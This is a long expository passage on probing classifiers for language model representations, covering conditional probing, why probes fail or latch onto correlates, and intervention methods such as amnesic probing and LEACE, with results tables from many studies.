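All these measures can still undervalue a representation that complements the word itself. In the earlier example with 100 test tokens, a lookup table labelled 86 correctly, and its errors included seven familiar words with an unusual tag. A vector could give the correct tag for those seven tokens and be zero everywhere else. A probe on this vector alone would get at most 37 right, by answering "noun" for the rest, so subtracting the baseline's score would give a large negative number. But combining the vector with the word's identity would raise the score from 86 to 93.

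Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this contribution directly. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the representation $R$, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract:

$$\text{Perf}([B;R]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

When performance is measured by cross-entropy, this estimates the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. Including the baseline in the input matters for a linear probe because a higher layer may have made the word's identity harder to extract. It would not change the mutual information, since a vector that identifies the sentence already contains everything in the baseline.

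Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo's two contextual layers, with layer 0 as the baseline. The figures are in bits.

| Property | Simple difference: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

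Layer 1's lead on part of speech halves from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This largely confirms Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 did better because word identity is easier to read there. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the simple difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from layer 0 fades and the part from context persists. The trends across layers stayed the same for named entities and sentiment.

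### What a failed probe shows

Belinkov quotes early studies that took low accuracy to mean that a property is not in the representation. If the model gives different texts different representations, that conclusion is wrong for any property that the text determines. A low score can only show that this probe, trained on this much data, could not extract the property from the representation.

The wrong type of probe can miss information that is present in a representation. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 at equal distances around a circle. A linear regression that predicts the digit's value from the two coordinates explains only 63% of the variance, even without noise, because 9 lies next to 0. A linear classifier with a separate score for each digit can tell all ten apart, so two linear probes can give different results on the same representation.

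Language models seem to store numbers in roughly this way. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a circular arrangement of digits in deeper layers. On three-digit arithmetic, linear probes did poorly at recovering the model's answer from those layers, while other probes were highly accurate. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a probe built to detect wave patterns and recovered integers from the number embeddings of nearly all the models it examined. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly show the pattern, so that model may store numbers less precisely or just differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave patterns across the layers of six models and treats its probes' accuracy as a lower bound.

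A linear probe can also fail on a property that the model stores linearly. A model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which makes them interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear and non-linear decoders differ in how many features they can recover when features overlap in this way. A gap between a linear and a multilayer probe is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores the property, although Li and Subramani present the comparison as a way to infer this.

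However, a more complex probe does not always change the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether text and vision models keep track of direction as a viewpoint turns. Non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy again rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong layer. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used linear probes to predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B had left to write in its answers to maths problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mainly in the middle third of the network and then levelled off at around 80 tokens. A researcher who probed only an early layer might have concluded that the model encodes no estimate of its answer's length. A probe on all layers together did better than a probe on any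 one layer.

The effect of a probe's class is easy to confuse with the effect of the layers it is given. Li and colleagues' logistic regression on GPT-2 made only 13% fewer coreference errors than the majority baseline, which looks close to a negative result. Their multilayer perceptron made 40% fewer and prompting 56% fewer, so GPT-2 evidently encodes much more about coreference than the logistic regression could extract. But the logistic regression received only the last layer, while the perceptron received a weighted mixture of all layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the more complex probe.

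Too little training data can produce the same result, as it did for Zhang and Bowman's probe on random word vectors with 1% of the labels. The best check is a learning curve, because if accuracy is still rising when all the labels have been used, the experiment has not shown that the probe cannot learn the property. Computing the online code produces this curve without extra training runs.

The easiest way to show that information is absent from a representation is to argue from the architecture. In a decoder-only model, for example, the vector of "love" at the start of a sentence cannot contain information about the words that follow. Without such an argument, a negative result needs a positive control, a case in which the property is known to be present and the same procedure finds it.

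In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect from a model's vectors whether it had seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations, his linear probes detected a difference of one to two accuracy points between layers 80% of the time. On real models he found no significant effect, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One result initially had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 when he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the texts. Since the method missed the known cases, its negative results elsewhere are weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark. Braun leaves open whether models represent familiarity with a text in this way.

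## Whether the probe reads the property or something that goes with it

A probe can fail even when the representation encodes the property. It can also succeed by finding a correlate, a feature that predicts the label in the probing data without being the property itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. When Gupta and colleagues' classifier ranked countries by dialling code, location was such a correlate.

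### Why held-out accuracy does not expose a correlate

Suppose we probe for past tense in data where half the sentences are in the past tense. Of these, 90% contain a time word such as "yesterday", while only 10% of the present-tense sentences do ("Yesterday's bread tastes stale"). One probe has learned only to detect time words, so it labels 90% of the sentences correctly. Another has learned to read the verb but gets one in ten wrong, so it also scores 90%. We can't tell them apart by testing on new sentences from the same source, because time words go with the past tense there too and both probes score 90% again. If we instead build a test set in which time words are equally common in both tenses, the first probe falls to 50% and the second stays at 90%.

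Even that test can miss a probe that mixes the property with a correlate. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a score of the form

$$s = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

In our example, $T$ is 1 for past-tense sentences and $N$ is 1 for sentences with a time word. With $\alpha = 0.6$, past-tense sentences score 1 or 1.6 and present-tense sentences score 0 or 0.6. Every past-tense sentence outscores every present-tense one, so the AUC is 1 however the experimenter balances the test set. But adding "yesterday" to a sentence raises its score by 60% of the gap between the tenses. This effect matters when someone treats the score as a matter of degree, or when noise brings some sentences close to the threshold.

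### Relative clauses and the word "who"

Several experiments from 2020 and 2021 broke such correlations. They used models from 2018 and 2019, so their scores do not apply to current systems, but the same problems can arise with any model.

In *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models*, Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues (2020) probed for whether a sentence with a relative clause is grammatical. They took sentences from American fiction and altered some of them by deleting the relativiser (the "who", "which" or "that" that introduces the clause) or swapping it for another. This gave them about 48,000 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They averaged each sentence's vectors and trained a logistic regression on the averages.

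They also tried a rule that calls a sentence grammatical if it contains a relativiser and ungrammatical otherwise. The rule was right 73.7% of the time, beating probes on two sets of static word vectors (69.2% and 71.0%) and a probe on layer 0 of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT (72.1%). Probes on layer 0 of BERT and RoBERTa did better, at about 80%, and probes on the best layers of the three models reached 83.0 to 85.5%. The rule beats guessing by 24 points, compared with 35 for the best BERT probe.

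The average hides large differences between types of sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Sentence | Relativiser rule | BERT layer 0 | BERT best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| Relativiser deleted | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| "who" changed to "which" | 0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| "which" changed to "who" | 0 | 1.7 | 47.9 |
| "which" changed to "that" | 100 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

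Changing "which" to "who" made every sentence in that group ungrammatical, but the probe on layer 0 classified nearly all of them as grammatical. This is because about 15,000 unaltered sentences in the training data contain "who", while "who" has wrongly replaced "which" in only 2,500. A probe that treats "who" as a sign of grammaticality is therefore right on about 86% of the training sentences that contain it. The probe on the best layer does better, but it still catches only about half of these errors, despite an overall accuracy of 84.6%.

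Mosbach and colleagues then wrote 32 test sentences by hand. They credit RoBERTa with recognising wrong relativisers, as in "a debate who was about". But RoBERTa's probe gave negative average scores to every type of sentence in this set, including the grammatical ones, so its negative scores for wrong relativisers are weak evidence that RoBERTa recognises the error.

### Parsing nonsense

In ordinary text, meaning correlates with syntax, so a probe can pick "dog" over "bone" as the subject of "ate" without analysing the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this clue. They trained probes on normal English sentences and tested them on copies in which invented words with regular English endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the correct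 syntactic tree stayed the same. They called these "Jabberwocky" sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

They applied two kinds of probe to the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. A perceptron probe predicts which words are directly linked in the tree and is scored by the percentage of links it finds. A structural probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words and is scored by the rank correlation between its predictions and the true distances.

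On nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but BERT still led static vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. Its natural baseline is a rule that ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this rule fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

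The drop shows that the probes relied partly on meaning, but it is weaker evidence about the models. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that it may come from training the probes on normal text, where using meaning helps. A fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words for that. The models may also produce poor vectors for words they have never seen.

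The task itself makes shortcuts easier, because these probes ignore the direction and type of each link. A sentence of $n$ words therefore has only $n^{n-2}$ possible trees, or 125 for five words, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, five words would have over a billion.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that structural probes are more likely to link two words the closer together they are, and that nearby nouns can mislead them. But the probes still find syntactic links far more accurately than a baseline that uses only linear distance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also finds that accuracy falls with distance, although deeper layers recover more of the long links. The study notes that people find long links harder too, so a probe's lower accuracy on them does not prove that it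 merely counts words.

### Learning from the neighbours

A probe can succeed on a random network by using information about nearby words, and this may also explain its success on a trained one. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, call this the context-only hypothesis, which holds that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words.

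To see whether the vectors contain enough information for this, they ran Zhang and Bowman's word-identity test on BERT and ELMo, using probes with 64 hidden units and 8,282 word types. From BERT's vectors, the probes named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. On layer 0, accuracy was between 6 and 12%. ELMo's best layer gave about 44% for each immediate neighbour.

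Most of the baselines in earlier sections cannot rule out the context-only hypothesis. Static vectors contain no information from the neighbouring words in a sentence, and control tasks measure only how well a probe memorises. An untrained network does mix in information from neighbours, but a trained one may store it in a more useful form without representing any grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann also offer another explanation for why part of speech is easiest to predict from lower layers and syntactic relations from higher ones. In BERT, the immediate neighbours are easiest to predict from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three positions away from layers 5 and 6. The layers may therefore differ in how far their context reaches rather than in the kind of grammar they represent.

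Limiting the probe's training data does not settle whether it reads the property itself, either. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label dependencies with 1,024 examples or fewer, layer 0 of BERT did better than layer 6, and layer 6 did better only with more examples. If layer 6 contained ready-made dependency labels, its advantage would be expected to be greatest when examples are scarce. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the probes first learn easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, for which clear information about the word itself is most useful. In Zhang and Bowman's study, training probes on a small number of labels distinguished trained encoders from untrained ones, but here it does not distinguish vectors with context from vectors without it.

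The nonsense sentences provide some evidence against the hypothesis that the probe only memorises combinations of familiar words. Such a probe would lose most of its information when the neighbouring words are invented, yet BERT kept its 20-point lead with the perceptron probe. The probe could still have used words like "the" and "of", which stayed in place, and the endings of the invented words.

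Correlates can also hide what a model has learned. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) examines edge probing tasks, in which a probe labels stretches of text or relations between them. Pretrained and random encoders often score about the same on these tasks, which the paper attributes largely to biased test items. With those items removed, even a linear probe shows a significant gap between the two kinds of encoder.

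### Equally accurate probes can rely on different things

An experimenter can edit a sentence so that only the correlate changes and measure how much the probe's score changes, instead of building a new test set. Klein did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One probe predicted whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the correlate was whether it praises the food. In the training data, the two agreed 90% of the time. Klein then took reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed and divided the average change in the probe's score by the difference in score between good and bad service. A result of 0 means the food makes no difference on average, and 1 means it changes the score as much as the service does.

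The table gives the range among probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one.

| Property | Correlate | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

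Equally accurate probes can differ several-fold in how much they rely on something that correlates with the property. Across the settings, more accurate probes sometimes relied on it more and sometimes less, so choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably reduce this reliance.

The training data seems to matter more than any natural link between first-person writing and negative reviews. People use the first person about equally often in good and bad product reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews in which it was correlated with negative reviews, the probes learned that correlation. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data contained no correlation, though some remained for food and service.

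When decorrelated data are unavailable, Klein recommends choosing the probe that does best on cases where the property and the correlate disagree. For service in Qwen, this lowered the effect of food from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUC by about 0.01. Adding probes trained on vectors with the correlate's direction removed lowered the effect of food to 0.34. Both methods require labels for the correlate, so they work only against correlates the experimenter has thought of.

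### Transfer to new constructions, phenomena and prompts

A probe that relies on a correlate should fail on data where that correlate is absent. Reblitz-Richardson's moral-language study tested for this by holding out sentence constructions from training. The probe's mean accuracy on the held-out constructions was 0.85, compared with 0.86 when it had trained on all four, while a classifier based on single words reached 0.60.

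One of the constructions is evidence that the probe did more than separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Giving a loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger is the moral act in this construction and giving it to a "wealthy" one is not, so the less pleasant word marks the moral act. The probe reached at least 0.80 on every held-out construction, including this one.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests worded to suggest the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time on the feature that the wording obscured, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers.

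The broadest test of transfer for a linguistic property so far is *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026), which probed 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, for grammaticality. The probe learns only a direction $\theta$, the mean vector of the grammatical sentences minus the mean of the ungrammatical ones, and uses it to score new sentences. Li and Kim count a probe as successful if it is significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five points.

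Probes trained on example sentences from linguistics publications succeeded on 13% of the 67 BLiMP datasets, each of which covers one kind of contrast, in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B. When probes were trained on one BLiMP dataset and tested on others, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 6.6 points higher if both datasets concerned the same phenomenon, such as agreement. But leaving out those pairs lowered the share of successful probes by only 2.2 points on average, so most of the success did not depend on training on the same kind of error.

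Li and Kim also tested two specific correlates. One was string probability, since grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should mislead any probe that relies on probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The other was general acceptability, which also depends on whether a sentence is plausible or true. They computed a direction $\phi$ from datasets about such properties and removed it from the probe:

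$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi$$

The probes worked about as well as before. When $\phi$ came from other grammaticality datasets instead, the probes could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the method removes a shared signal when there is one.

These results are good evidence that the direction tracks grammaticality, but the relationship is weak. Average accuracy in English was only 67% across the five strongest models, partly because Li and Kim used a simple probe and did not search for the best layer. In the Llama models, probes trained on English worked nearly as well on other languages as probes trained on those languages, but they did much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

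Prompt wording can also correlate with the property a probe is meant to read. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied difference-of-means probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the resulting 36 pairs around identical task texts. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the directions do share something across wordings, but most of each direction is specific to its pair of wordings.

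The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are few, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families. Because the difference comes from the wording, an experimenter has to vary the wording, and adding more test items would not help.

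### Labels from an automatic tagger

Labels can introduce correlates of their own when a program assigns them. Taggers tend to make the same mistake in similar places, for example by always tagging an unfamiliar capitalised word as a name. A probe can learn to repeat such mistakes from its training labels, and if the test labels come from the same tagger, the repeated mistakes are scored as correct. A probe cannot learn random mistakes, which only lower its measured accuracy.

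Suppose a tagger is wrong on five of every 100 words, and two probes each agree with it on 90 of the 95 words it tags correctly. On the five it gets wrong, the first probe repeats the tagger's mistakes and the second gives the correct tags. The first probe then scores 95% against the tagger's labels and the second scores 90%. Scoring against correct labels reverses these results.

Belinkov et al. and Dalvi et al. both used automatic tags, and we can't tell from their results how much this matters. For example, the gap between the two Arabic encoders was smaller on automatically tagged text than on hand-tagged text, but the texts were also different.

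A program that builds the dataset can also introduce errors. Mosbach and colleagues used an automatic parser to decide whether a relativiser was the subject or the object of its clause. English speakers can drop an object relativiser, as in "the dress that I bought", but not a subject relativiser, as in "children who eat vegetables", so a parsing error could give an altered sentence the wrong label.

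The simplest safeguard is to test on labels from another source, even if the training labels are automatic. Wang and colleagues did this in their grammaticality study by testing on linguists' sentences. A few of the sentences they damaged were still grammatical, as can happen when the deleted word is optional, and so were mislabelled. But reproducing those errors would not improve a probe's score on the linguists' sentences.

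### When the correlate is part of the property

Some correlates are arguably part of having the property. English marks most plural nouns with an ending, so a probe that detects the "s" in "dogs" has found the mark of the plural rather than an accident of the dataset. On this view, it would be wrong to penalise the probe for using the ending, just as it would be wrong to fault a reader for recognising questions by their word order.

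The definition in *Probing the Probes* does not resolve this. It would count the -s ending as spurious because the ending is not necessary for plurality, since "children" and "sheep" can be plural without it. The ending is not sufficient either, since "bus" is singular, and Hewitt and Liang found that their multilayer probes labelled singular names like "Systems" as plural. Yet the ending is how English expresses the plural of most nouns.

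Negation in Klein's experiment is similar. Changing "doesn't work" to "fails" removes a negation and is meant to leave the opinion unchanged, but replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion harsher. Negation edits moved the probes' scores somewhat even when the training data contained no correlation. Klein suspects that the edits changed the strength of the opinion, which a perfect sentiment probe should detect. Likewise, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell treat meaning as a distraction because they follow a linguistic tradition that defines syntax independently of meaning. Someone who rejects that definition could regard part of the drop on nonsense words as legitimate.

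Whether a correlate undermines the fifth premise therefore depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that a model's vectors distinguish singular from plural nouns in ordinary English, a probe that reads endings supports it. If the claim is that the model has a single representation of plurality covering "dogs", "children" and "the sheep are", the probe must also work on nouns whose endings don't match their number. One could train it on regular nouns and test it on irregular ones, and on singular nouns that end in "s", such as "bus".

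No set of such tests can cover every correlate. A service probe whose output doesn't change with the food might still respond to the price. Klein recommends that anyone who claims to measure a concept should list the plausible correlates and report a test for each, and regards passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

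## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe may read the right property even if the model does not use it. Researchers train the probe on frozen vectors after training the model, so the probe's success is not tied to the model's output. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the representation, and the model uses it if changing it in the representation changes the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, and showed that a property can be decodable without being used.

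### Probing for a property that cannot help

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues built three control datasets from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. The main verb of every sentence is in the past tense in the first dataset (69,652 pairs), every subject is singular in the second (102,452 pairs), and every object is singular in the third (43,178 pairs). Because the controlled property never varies within a dataset, it cannot help a model choose between the three answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

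They then probed the networks' sentence vectors on separate data in which the property does vary. The words that mark the property in the probe's test data did not occur in its training data, so memorising the marker words in training would not help. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varies | Property constant | Random word vectors: property varies | Property constant |
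|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant hardly changes probe accuracy. A considerable part of that accuracy comes from the pretrained static word vectors the networks started with. When the networks start with random word vectors instead, the probes lose 19 to 20 points on tense and 10 to 12 on subject and object number, but they still do about equally well whether or not the property is held constant. The remaining 13 to 19 points above guessing need not come from training at all, because probes can also beat guessing on random networks.

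The control datasets probably include some present-tense sentences by mistake, because the labels from the parser used to select sentences agreed with those of an existing probing dataset only 88 to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained LSTMs to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" doesn't affect the answer, but probes still detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to keep information they don't need.

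These experiments show that a model can encode information it does not need, but they do not show which properties a given language model ignores. Finding that out requires changing the representation and observing the output.

### Nudging the hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this for subject-verb agreement in a two-layer LSTM language model. They tested whether the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when at least three words separate the verb from its subject. The intervention has five steps.

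1. Train probes to predict, from the network's internal state, whether the main verb will be singular or plural.
2. Let the model read a new sentence up to the subject, then stop it.
3. Apply the probe and compare its prediction with the correct number.
4. Change the state slightly so that the probe's error shrinks.
5. Let the model read the rest of the sentence from the changed state.

The fourth step uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error $L$ grows fastest. The experimenter moves the state $h$ a little way in the opposite direction:

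$$h' = h - \eta\, \nabla_h L(g(h), z)$$

Here $g$ is the probe, $z$ the correct number and $\eta$ the step size, which Giulianelli and colleagues set to 0.5. If the probe is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 when the subject is singular, the gradient is $0.8\,w$, and the state moves by $-0.4\,w$, towards "singular".

In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model at first gave "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the nudge, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69, while the scores of the words in between barely changed. On the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4% on original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6% on nonsense variants with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct sentences out of 41. The second is 18 more out of 369, which is better evidence.

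The gain shows that the model's later steps respond to the direction the probe found. It doesn't show that the model can repair its own mistakes, because the nudge relies on the correct answer. Other results fit this. The change persisted as the model processed later words, and it spread to parts of the network that the researchers had not touched. Even without any intervention, probes on the upper layer's memory cell were right 91% of the time on sentences where the model chose the correct verb, but only 65% where it chose the wrong one.

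### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's vectors. If the model relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

To delete a property, they train a linear probe, find the direction it uses, and flatten the vectors along that direction. For a single weight vector $w$, the projection is

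$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad h' = P h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. After the projection $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every vector, so the probe gives them all the same score. With $K$ labels, the probe has $K$ weight vectors and the projection removes all their directions at once.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the average noun is at $(7, 1)$ and the average verb at $(5, -10)$, and the probe's direction is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The noun's score is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$ and the verb's is −5. Subtracting $5w$ from the noun gives $(4, -3)$, and adding $5w$ to the verb gives $(8, -6)$. Both now score zero on this probe, but a new probe with the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ can still separate them. The procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, therefore trains another probe, removes its direction too, and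 continues until a new probe does no better than the global majority baseline. In this example, the second round moves every vector to $(0, 0)$, which removes all other information along with the property.

Any damage to a vector can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm as removing the property, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property. The second gives the model the correct labels for the property after the removal and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss can be attributed to the missing property.

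They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers each. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed anything from the vectors.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words after removal | After random removal | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
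| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The part-of-speech results are convincing because removing random directions does far less harm. Removing information about the 12 tags also hurt BERT's guesses of hidden words where one would expect, cutting its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17%, but on nouns only from 43 to 34%. After the removal, it replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence.

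Elazar and colleagues' evidence that dependency labels matter for word prediction is much weaker than their conclusion implies. Their method removed nearly all of the vector, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much harm. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that the model uses the labels.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable information that makes no difference to word prediction. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59%, but BERT predicts words just as well after this information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them from some middle layers lowered accuracy a little. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the drop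 in word-prediction accuracy after removal (0.085), although six properties are too few to establish much.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes pick up features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not entail use. These conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary, because the first concerns one property, subject-verb agreement, and the second uses counterexamples to reject a general rule. Agreement was also a favourable case for finding use. The probe predicted the number of the coming verb, which is almost the same as the output under test, and the researchers intervened at the subject, in sentences built to require agreement. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties on general word prediction, where a phrase boundary, for example, may rarely decide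 which word is right.

The interventions also differ. A nudge can show an effect by changing the value of a property while leaving the rest of the vector nearly intact. Removal tests whether the model can work without the property, but it may also destroy a lot of other information.

### The wrong direction, and what linear removal leaves behind

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that removing a property from a representation can make a model seem to use that property when it does not. A probe can rely on features that correlate with the property in the probing data, even when the property alone would give perfect accuracy, because training also favors a wide margin between the classes.

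Suppose each person is represented by two numbers, the first for gender and the second for profession, and the closest examples of the two genders are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. A probe that uses only the first number separates them with a margin of 1 on each side. A probe that adds the two numbers has the direction $(1, 1)$ and a margin of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training to maximize the margin selects it. Removing that direction from a person at $(3, 1)$ subtracts 2 from both numbers and leaves $(1, -1)$. A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of the second number now gives the opposite answer, although it never used the gender number.

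Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers trained not to use the concept. One classified pairs of sentences by whether they contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "never", which often appear in contradictions. Removing the concept should have changed nothing, but whenever concept and task were correlated in the data used for removal, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. An experimenter following Elazar and colleagues' method would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation. The random-direction control does little to prevent this mistake, because removing random directions seldom removes the features that the task needs.

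Removal can also miss information that the model uses. Iterative projection deletes only what a linear probe can find, but the model's later layers are nonlinear. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers could still predict most words' tags, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A model that does just as well after a linear removal may still be using the property in another form.

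### Removing less

The main reply to the charge of collateral damage is a method that removes less. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that, for any convex measure of error such as cross-entropy, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Making the averages equal is therefore enough. In the noun and verb example, the averages $(7, 1)$ and $(5, -10)$ differ along the direction $(2, 11)$. Projecting out that one direction moves both to $(6.6, -1.2)$ and leaves the other dimension intact. Iterative projection needed two rounds and removed both dimensions.

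Their method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors, $W$ rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With 18 part-of-speech tags, this method removes 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors, whereas 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still did not erase the tags completely.

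In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran part of the BERT experiment with both methods. Word prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

| Property | Iterative projection | Random control | Least-squares erasure | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
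| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 85 points with iterative projection but by only seven with the gentler method, so nearly all of the original loss came from damage to other information. The evidence that the model uses the properties still became stronger, because removal now does more harm than its random control for all three. Restoring the correct labels also brought accuracy back to between 96 and 97% in every case.

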